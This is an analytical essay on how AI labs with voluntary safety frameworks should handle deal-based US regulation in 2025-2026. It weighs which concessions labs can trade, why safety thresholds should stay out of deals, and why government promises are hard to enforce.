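# How safety-focused AI labs should deal with governments that treat regulation as a bargain

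## What it means for a government to treat regulation as a bargain

A small number of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have begun to decide when those models may go on sale, who may use them and what checks come first. They can do this by general law or by settling terms with each lab separately. The United States has mainly settled terms separately since 2025, under President Donald Trump, who took office promising to leave the industry alone. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) lists export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing guidelines among the tools, and finds few published standards behind them.

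Some labs have publicly said they will guard or hold back a model that proves dangerous. When these labs bargain with a government, they have to consider whether they may trade away those precautions, a question ordinary manufacturers seldom face.

In deal-based regulation, a government negotiates with each company separately over how to treat it, in exchange for something the government wants. This differs from rule-based regulation, in which a government publishes duties in advance and applies them to every company in the same position. A concession is anything a lab gives up or promises in order to get better treatment.

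Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, finish identical models in the same week, and both need a permit to sell abroad. If the government applies a rule, they submit the same test results, wait the same thirty days and get the same answer. If it treats regulation as a bargain, Birch's chief executive offers government departments the model at half price and has a permit in four days, while Alder offers nothing and hears in week six that officials still have concerns. Nothing about Alder's model explains the delay, so its engineers have nothing to fix and its lawyers have no standard to cite in court. Birch is also less secure than it looks, because its permit depends on officials who have learned that it will make concessions, and they can demand more later.

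Real systems mix rules with bargaining. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration finished a written framework for reviewing advanced models, then told a handful of firms that it would not publish it. Even a carefully written procedure is not rule-based regulation if most of the industry cannot read it, because no outsider can check whether officials apply it equally.

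### Government by deal before AI

The legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named the practice in "Regulation by Deal" (2009), an article on the US response to the 2008 financial crisis. Officials set different terms for each rescue. They sold the investment bank Bear Stearns to JP Morgan with $30 billion of public support. They took over most of the insurer AIG from its shareholders, but let shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep part of their stake. Davidoff and Zaring argued that officials stretched the law without truly breaking it, and cared more about closing the next deal than about consistency. Eric Posner posted the article's abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, but thought the executive had exploited gaps in the law where Davidoff and Zaring saw constraint.

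*The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring 2016), a later work by the same authors, bears more directly on AI because it examines what happens when deals become an everyday tool. It acknowledges that deals have real advantages. Rulemaking in the United States is slow because an agency must publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court. A deal skips all of that, and in an emergency the time saved can outweigh everything else. But nobody outside the negotiations can object beforehand, and haste produces terms the government later cannot escape, as with the rescue of Fannie and Freddie, where it had still found no way out after eight years.

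*Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) also explains why so few people challenge such deals. A company that fears reprisal will hesitate to sue, and a rival that loses out may prefer to seek its own deal. Congress cannot easily supervise the executive's private bargains, and courts often find that a plaintiff who never competed for a contract has no right to contest it. The paper proposes four limits on deals made outside a crisis: the government should publish the terms, take time over them, find a reasonable basis in statute, and treat companies in similar positions alike. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring admit that these are soft principles, which courts may not enforce.

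Much therefore depends on whether advanced AI is an emergency. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House turned towards vetting models in the spring of 2026, after labs built some that could find security flaws in software extraordinarily quickly. The comparison with 2008 helps the government most when it first encounters such a model. It gets weaker with every later release, because officials have had more time to write a rule.

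### What each side can offer

A government has more to trade than money. It can offer, withhold or take away:

- contracts, up to shutting a lab out of government systems altogether, as the Pentagon set out to do to Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute over contract terms;
- permission to release or export a model;
- a say over customers: Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI;
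- investigations, which officials can open, widen or drop;
- relief from other laws, such as tariffs or state AI statutes;
- promotion abroad, including faster licence reviews and access to federal credit for companies in its AI export programme.

A lab can offer:

- money, in the form of discounts, shares or a revenue share, which is a payment to the government of a fixed part of the sales it permits;
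- access, above all pre-release testing, in which officials examine a model before launch for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards;
- information about test results, security incidents and software flaws;
- promises about future conduct, such as hiring an auditor or investing at home;
- dropped restrictions, especially limits on use, the contract terms that forbid a customer certain uses of a model;
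- public support, or silence.

Public support is easy to underrate because companies give up nothing immediate by offering it. Chris Hughes, writing in The American Prospect, recalls that chief executives quit Trump's advisory councils in 2017 over his remarks on the violence in Charlottesville, but that business leaders kept quiet through far larger disputes in 2025. He calls the system "rule by deal" and regards that silence as one of its main results.

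### Voluntary safety frameworks

A voluntary safety framework is a lab's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. When tests suggest a model has reached it, the lab promises to add protections, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its files, and to hold the model back if those protections aren't enough.

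The lab enforces all this itself. Its staff run the tests, and its executives judge the results and can also rewrite the framework, sometimes with the board. A company that lies about following its framework may be liable under consumer or securities law, but one that openly amends it usually won't be.

A lab's safety framework is open to bargaining if no law requires it, because both sides know that the chief executive could change it within days. If the lab were under a legal duty, it could tell officials that it was not free to agree to their demands.

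California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers to publish updates on their security protocols and protects employees who report risks, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* explains. Three months later Trump signed an order against state AI laws without putting a federal framework in their place. The centre accepts that fifty different state regimes would burden companies, but objects that the order leaves them unsure of their legal obligations.

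The closest thing to a common federal standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the December announcements list as SpaceX). The one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that it carries no penalties. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors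 to finish. The labs have now made their promises to the White House as well, but the Accord gives no one the power to enforce them. Because the administration has only a moral claim to these promises, it can also waive them in private.

### Ordinary negotiation and unrelated threats

Every regulator negotiates. Competition authorities approve a merger once the companies agree to sell a division, and drug regulators negotiate the wording of labels with manufacturers. In these talks, the regulator's demands serve the purpose for which the legislature granted its power. If the two sides reach no agreement, the company still has a tolerable fallback, because it receives a reasoned decision that it can appeal.

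A demand backed by an unrelated threat is different, because officials are using a power that exists for one purpose to get something else. Bloomberg Law's *Skadden Steers Intel in Deal With Trump to Boost Chipmaker* (2025) reports that nine large law firms together pledged nearly $1 billion in free legal services to avoid executive orders like those Trump had issued against their rivals. Hughes describes how the drug company Pfizer, threatened with a 100 percent tariff, cut its prices for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and won a three-year exemption.

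A fair check is whether the agency could print its reason in a public decision. It could print that it refused a licence because the model's safeguards failed, but not that it refused because the company would not praise its policy.

The AI cases of 2026 are harder to classify. Trump's June order on testing disclaims any mandatory scheme and invokes no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) contrasts it with the administration's compact for universities, which was also voluntary on paper but backed by threats over grants and visas. Within two weeks of the order, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models after Amazon reported a way around their safeguards. The controls responded to a safety concern, so they were related to the subject of the order. But government and industry had no agreed scale for how serious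 such a weakness must be to justify action, and one source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), that a scale might have made the controls unnecessary. Every lab that officials later invited to volunteer for testing knew about the controls on Anthropic.

The administration sees its dealings with AI companies as a partnership. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's latest release. Companies tend to describe the relationship in similar terms. In NPR's *How President Trump reshaped capitalism in 2025*, the chip designer Nvidia said that Trump concentrates on national security and American prosperity in their discussions.

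This approach has critics on both the left and the right. The sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, describes it as hyper-regulation that puts executive discretion above public accountability. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Trump's government by deal* criticizes harsh rules with plentiful exemptions "at a price" and the lobbying that follows.

### Three positions a lab can take

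A lab can bargain with the government where that helps, and the best reason to do so is that the terms will be set with or without it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, and the government holds classified intelligence that no company can replicate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the testing framework before officials finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A lab that stays away leaves the drafting to competitors who may care less about safety. Even Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden official who thinks the country should never have reached this point, told Axios that cooperation was now right for both sides.

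A lab can instead refuse to trade away safety commitments, even if it bargains over other things. A safety commitment is valuable because the lab keeps it even when that is difficult. Once a lab has traded one away, officials know that the others are negotiable, and outsiders have reason to trust its later promises less. The people who would bear the risk are also not part of the negotiation, so they cannot consent to the trade.

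Or a lab can accept only terms that become general rules. A duty that binds every competitor doesn't put a careful lab at a disadvantage, and if the duty is published, outsiders can see whether labs are meeting it. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that by June 2026 executives at leading AI companies were themselves asking for formal rules, having found case-by-case treatment worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. But this approach requires someone with the power and the will to make the rule, and the rule must be good. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs already fear that frameworks shaped by a few large firms will entrench those firms, and Just Security warns that making the present process mandatory could lock in that advantage.

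The three positions lead to different responses when officials offer Alder its permit on condition that it drop one test from its safety framework. A lab that trades would ask how much protection the test gives, and might agree if another test covers the same danger. A lab that keeps safety out of bargaining would refuse whatever officials offered. A lab of the third kind would tell officials to publish the standard they want and apply it to Birch as well. A lab can also combine the second and third positions by refusing to trade away its precautions while campaigning for a law that would require them of everyone.

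### Main US events, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which Skadden, a law firm, says advised reconsidering existing rules and suspending some investigations.
- August 2025: Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- August 2025: The government took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel.
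- September 2025: California passed Senate Bill 53.
- December 2025: Trump signed the order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems.
- 5 May 2026: The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.
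- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.
- July 2026: OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6 after negotiating with the government.
- 4 August 2026: Officials told a handful of firms that the review framework would stay unpublished.
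- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the White House Accord.
- 15 October 2026: Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had adopted its charter.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the six companies set the Accord's first deadlines, for 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

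## Deciding what a lab can trade and what it should keep out of the deal

A lab that is willing to bargain should decide what it will trade before officials make an offer. Once a permit is a phone call away, almost any concession looks small. Three questions sort most concessions in advance:

- Can the lab reverse it? A discount ends with the contract, but a lab can't take back information that officials have already read.
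- Does it change the danger to people outside the deal? A weaker safeguard does, and a lower price doesn't.
- Would the lab do it anyway? A lab that already lets outside experts test its models before launch gives up little by letting officials do the same.

A lab should decide what to trade mainly by how each concession affects the danger to outsiders. If a concession raises that danger, the lab should refuse whatever the government offers, because it would be trading away other people's safety. If the danger stays the same, the concession is an ordinary commercial term, and the lab should ask for more in return if it can't reverse it. Some concessions make outsiders safer, such as warning officials about a software flaw. If the lab would give the warning anyway, it should do so openly and ask for nothing, because officials who give something in return for a warning will wonder what happens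 when they stop.

| Concession | Can the lab reverse it? | Does it change the danger to outsiders? | Would the lab do it anyway? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | Future payments only | No, unless the money comes out of safety work | No | Trade, with a fixed sum and an end date |
| Early model access | Partly: the lab can end access, but officials keep what they learned | Usually lowers it, if officials keep the model secure | Often | Give without a price, on written security terms |
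| Sharing test results | No | Usually lowers it, unless a leak helps attackers | Often | Give without a price, leaving out details an attacker could use |
| Dropping a limit on use | On paper, but with difficulty once the customer depends on the model | Depends on the limit | No | Trade limits that protect only the lab; keep those that protect other people |
| Lowering a safety threshold, so that a more dangerous model passes | The wording, yes; harm from a released model, no | Raises it, unless the old threshold was stricter than it needed to be | Only if new evidence supports the change | Keep out of the deal; revise separately, with published reasons |

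Limits on use are the hardest terms to sort into those a lab can trade and those it should keep out of the deal. A clause against reselling a model protects the lab's revenue. But Anthropic kept two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, that protect people who aren't party to the contract. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official objected that such categories have wide grey areas and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate every use separately. That is a good reason to define the limits more precisely, but only a weak reason to drop them.

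A lab's negotiators have a motive to find that a concession is harmless, so somebody else should assess in writing, before the talks begin, whether it would be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains part of such a check. A named officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A chief executive who follows that procedure can't concede a threshold on the spot, although a willing board could still approve the change quickly.

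### How selling one commitment weakens the others

Suppose Alder, the imaginary lab waiting for an export permit, has a framework that requires a filter to block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. Government scientists complain that the filter also blocks their legitimate work. An official offers to grant the permit this week if Alder loosens the filter for everyone, and Alder agrees.

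The deal confirmed to the official that Alder was willing to trade the filter and that delaying a permit was enough to make it do so. The next time the government wants something, it can start by delaying another permit, so Alder should expect a repeat demand.

People outside the government, such as customers and foreign regulators, had read Alder's other thresholds as its judgment of what was dangerous. Now they have to ask whether each threshold reflects that judgment or remains only because no one has made an offer for it yet. Alder can't reassure them by promising to keep the rest, because it made the same promise about the filter. If it hid the deal and a newspaper finds out, people will also wonder how many other deals it has hidden.

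The deal also changes how Alder's own staff behave. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, says the earlier versions pushed its teams to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse by making safeguards a requirement for launch. Engineers have less reason to spend a year meeting a requirement if they expect executives to trade it away. Competitors may loosen their filters as well. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and fear that some will use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

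Most of this is reasoning from incentives, but Anthropic's revision provides some evidence. Williams and Freund report that it made some people lose trust in the company's other commitments, even though Anthropic had explained itself at length. They were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive after studying the reasons. A lab can win critics over this way if it changes a threshold on technical grounds, but not if it made the change as part of a deal, because then it has no technical grounds to publish.

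### Extra safety promised to win favour

A lab can also make the opposite trade. Birch, Alder's competitor, promises yearly outside audits to an administration that worries about AI, and officials review its models faster in return. Two years later, a new administration with no interest in audits ends the faster reviews, and Birch drops the audits.

The promise had some value because the public was safer while the audits lasted. But legislators may have seen no need to require audits because Birch already had them. Outsiders may also take the end of the audits as a sign that the danger has passed, even though only the favour has ended.

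The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks companies' support for regulation followed this pattern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest developers. It later told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill.

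AI Now blames a political shift towards deregulation. That explanation fits the dates only loosely, since Altman's fifteen months ended in August 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. A company can also want regulation in general and sincerely dislike a particular bill. Even so, the episode shows how easily a company can endorse rules that nobody has written yet.

A lab can avoid Birch's mistake by offering only extra precautions that it would take even if the government gave it nothing in return. It should also say at the start what evidence about the danger would lead it to stop taking them.

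### How voluntary promises have fared

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

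Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who report flaws. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where those documents showed that the company had done what it promised.

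The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A score of zero in this study can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. The companies mostly hadn't promised to publish evidence, and a security team has good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. Some of the firms largely don't build their own models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what anyone did. But Wang and colleagues did find a fault in the design of the commitments, because the White House had set up no way to monitor them. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments,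 which remain in place unmonitored. The study recommends that future commitments be precise, suit the company making them, and come with public evidence. A lab could use these criteria to draft any safety promise it makes to a government.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a later assessment of the labs' own frameworks, the July 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Several of the reviewers share the institute's worries, so another panel might have graded less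 harshly, but readers can check the finding about pause commitments by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and committed to pause if a model reached a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stricter future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a public list of safety goals that it does not consider binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

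Anthropic said its old thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The company also pointed to an "anti-regulatory political climate" and to safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that found the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

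Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one lab pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful lab will lose its ability to do safety research. The company accepts that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

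The revision came out on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an ultimatum over the company's limits on military use. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", but offered no connection beyond the timing. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the two were unrelated, and a source told CNN the same in a story carried by the television station KRDO. The company's denial doesn't settle the question, but a weaker pause commitment did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on how it could use the models. The political climate that Anthropic complained of was a lack of rules binding its competitors, not a threat. This evidence doesn't support citing the revision as a concession to the government.

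In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Future of Life Institute founder Max Tegmark blames AI companies for the competition they now cite as a reason for loosening their guardrails. He says they stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He calls Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

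The companies answer that stopping on their own would achieve little and that they do want rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei has called for heavier regulation that leaves fewer decisions to companies. Anthropic also says its policy helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI urges governments to act quickly and supports both public testing before release and collective measures to slow development when safety falls behind.

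Nobody can test Tegmark's claim about what would have happened. The history of SB 1047 supports his complaint about the past, and the companies' recent statements don't rebut it, since most came after the race was well under way. Even Williams and Freund, who accept Anthropic's argument about competition, think the company's campaigning for regulation falls short of what that argument requires.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

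Some frameworks explicitly make a lab's duties depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark.

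OpenAI has since started to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed evidence that a coming model, Astra, was near the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework, rating Astra critical and requiring stronger safeguards before release.

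Anthropic had its own escape clause from the beginning. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic's current policy instead starts from a more modest set of promises and adds to them in certain conditions, which concern models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions,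 delaying development if it needs to. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

In a system of separate deals, these clauses let one lab's concession spread to others. If officials persuade Birch to release a high-risk model without the usual safeguards, OpenAI's clause may apply, and OpenAI could lower its own requirements without any official asking it to. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors holds only while all of them have strong precautions, so one private deal with Birch could suspend it. A lab with such a clause should find out why a competitor lowered its standards before doing the same. If the government asked for the change, the lab should say so publicly and challenge the request, because lowering its own standards would give officials the same concession from a second lab.

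### Arguments for bargaining over safety

Supporters of bargaining can point out that a safety duty written into a contract or licence would have an enforcer, which the 2023 commitments lacked. This is a good argument for adding safety duties to a deal, but it doesn't justify removing any, and it assumes that the government will keep wanting them. An official who can enforce a private term can usually waive it in private too, so the lab should publish the term and have an outside auditor report on it publicly.

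Frameworks were always open to revision. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the changelog lists eight revisions in less than three years. Some tightened the policy, such as the one in April 2026 that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Others loosened it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question didn't call for it.

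A lab that can never revise its framework will end up defending tests that no longer measure anything useful, but not every revision is legitimate. The lab should ask whether it would still make the change if the officials withdrew their offer. If so, it can publish its reasons and make the change outside the negotiation. If not, it is making the change in exchange for the offer.

The hardest objection is that a lab that refuses everything may leave government work to less careful competitors. OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours after the government cut off Anthropic, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left wide room for military use. By refusing, a lab can lose its influence over how a government uses AI.

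If a lab loses a government contract because it won't drop its safety limits, the harm to the public depends on which competitor replaces it. If the competitor would accept the same limits, the public loses little. If it would accept none, keeping the contract is valuable, and the lab might reasonably give up money or commercial terms to do so. But the risk of being replaced doesn't justify dropping the precautions that made the lab the more careful choice. Every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the government ends up with several suppliers and no safeguards. A lab that keeps its safety thresholds out of the deal can still offer a lower price, faster service, engineers to help with installation and early access for testing.

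## Estimating whether the government will keep its side

Once a lab has decided what it can trade, it has to estimate how long it will keep what it gets in return. A government is harder to hold to a bargain than a business customer, which the lab can usually sue for breaking a contract. The government can change the law behind a promise and replace the people who made it.

### Why a government often cannot bind itself

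During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators didn't have the money to close every failing savings bank, so they persuaded healthy banks and outside investors to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count the amount they had overpaid, called "supervisory goodwill", towards their legally required capital reserves. In 1989 Congress banned the practice. Three of the buyers sued, but regulators liquidated two of them for missing the new reserve requirements, and the third survived only by raising private capital.

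In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for buyers of failing savings and loans, seven years after Congress changed the law and took away the accounting treatment regulators had promised them. The Court held that the government owed the buyers damages because their contracts made it bear the risk of such a change. But it also accepted that the contracts couldn't stop Congress from changing the law, so the buyers never got the promised treatment back. A lab in their position might win money years after it needed permission to launch. It would also need a contract as explicit as theirs, which many AI deals lack.

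An official's spoken assurance is even less reliable. In 1945 a family of Idaho farmers told a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres of wheat over an earlier sowing of winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. But a published regulation excluded reseeded land, and when drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded acres. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority, even if the official doesn't know it.

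Four justices dissented, and one of them, Robert Jackson, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations. A lab has lawyers to do that, so it can expect less sympathy. But the farmers could have looked up the rule, whereas most AI companies can't read the review framework that the White House finished in August 2026.

Even an official with full authority speaks only for one agency. On 2 September 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked." The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models had ended in July, but satisfying Commerce did not remove the Pentagon's designation.

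Officials can also withdraw a favour after the company has promised something in return. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that the White House had shelved new limits on the H20, the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. One of its sources said the change followed Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. Nvidia (2025) later disclosed that the government had told the company that same day that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia still announced the investments, of up to $500 billion, on 14 April. A day later it warned of a charge of about $5.5 billion on H20 exports, according to *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* (Goldman, 2025). The eventual charge was $4.5 billion.

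The White House didn't respond when NPR asked about the reprieve, so it's unclear whether officials broke a promise or never made one. Even if there was an unwritten understanding, Nvidia would have had little basis to sue over it. The understanding would also have depended on officials who might soon leave. The Commerce Department bureau that writes export controls lost many senior staff that February, including the country's most senior expert on the controls, according to Feng and Allyn.

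### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a company's position can weaken even if both sides began in good faith. A mining company choosing between countries can ask for low taxes because it can take its money elsewhere. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it. High profits make this more likely because they make the original terms look too generous. By then, local firms may also have learned to do the work.

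The risk that the government won't keep its side is a case of what economists call the hold-up problem. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the contract can't cover everything that might happen later. The other side can demand better terms, because the investor would lose too much by leaving. An investor who foresees this invests less, which leaves both sides worse off.

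*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Rich countries also change terms after companies have invested. Britain, for example, raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

The pattern is much weaker in high technology. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, report that manufacturers, especially those with advanced technology, mostly kept their bargaining power. A country that wanted their next product had a reason to treat them well. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers came to depend on them. Allies helped some mining companies too. When Chile nationalized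 its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

Thomas and Worrall explain mathematically why the next product matters. They assume that no court can enforce the bargain, so the government keeps its word only while it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from taking everything now. If both sides knew which round was the last, the government would take everything in that round, so the company would refuse to invest. The company does best if it starts small and invests more over time, and the government receives its share of the profits later. Chemical companies have followed similar advice. They built plants in stages, even when building all at once would have been cheaper, so that they had something new to offer when officials pressed them.

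An administration in its final year has less to lose by breaking a promise, since most of the later benefits of keeping it will go to its successor.

### What a lab has sunk and what it can withhold

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Labs that rent their computing power make commitments that are almost as hard to escape. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

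These commitments force a lab to sell to somebody, and it may need the government's permission to do so. The buyer doesn't have to be the government, because a data centre, unlike a mine, can serve customers anywhere.

The most valuable thing a lab can withhold from a government department that buys its models is the next model. It can also withhold updates and the engineers who install them. This doesn't work against an agency that controls exports, because by the time a model is ready to sell, the lab has already paid to train it and loses revenue every week the sale is delayed. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company's staff hurried to Washington, and Semafor reported that its coming share sale added to the pressure.

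Withholding a model also stops putting pressure on a customer once the customer finds another supplier. In March the Pentagon was still running Anthropic's models on classified systems in its war with Iran while treating the company as a security threat, according to CFR, a foreign policy research organisation. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and would no longer rely on one provider, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon had an interest in making the switch sound easy, but even a partial move in under four months suggests that a lab can't count on a customer staying dependent on it for long.

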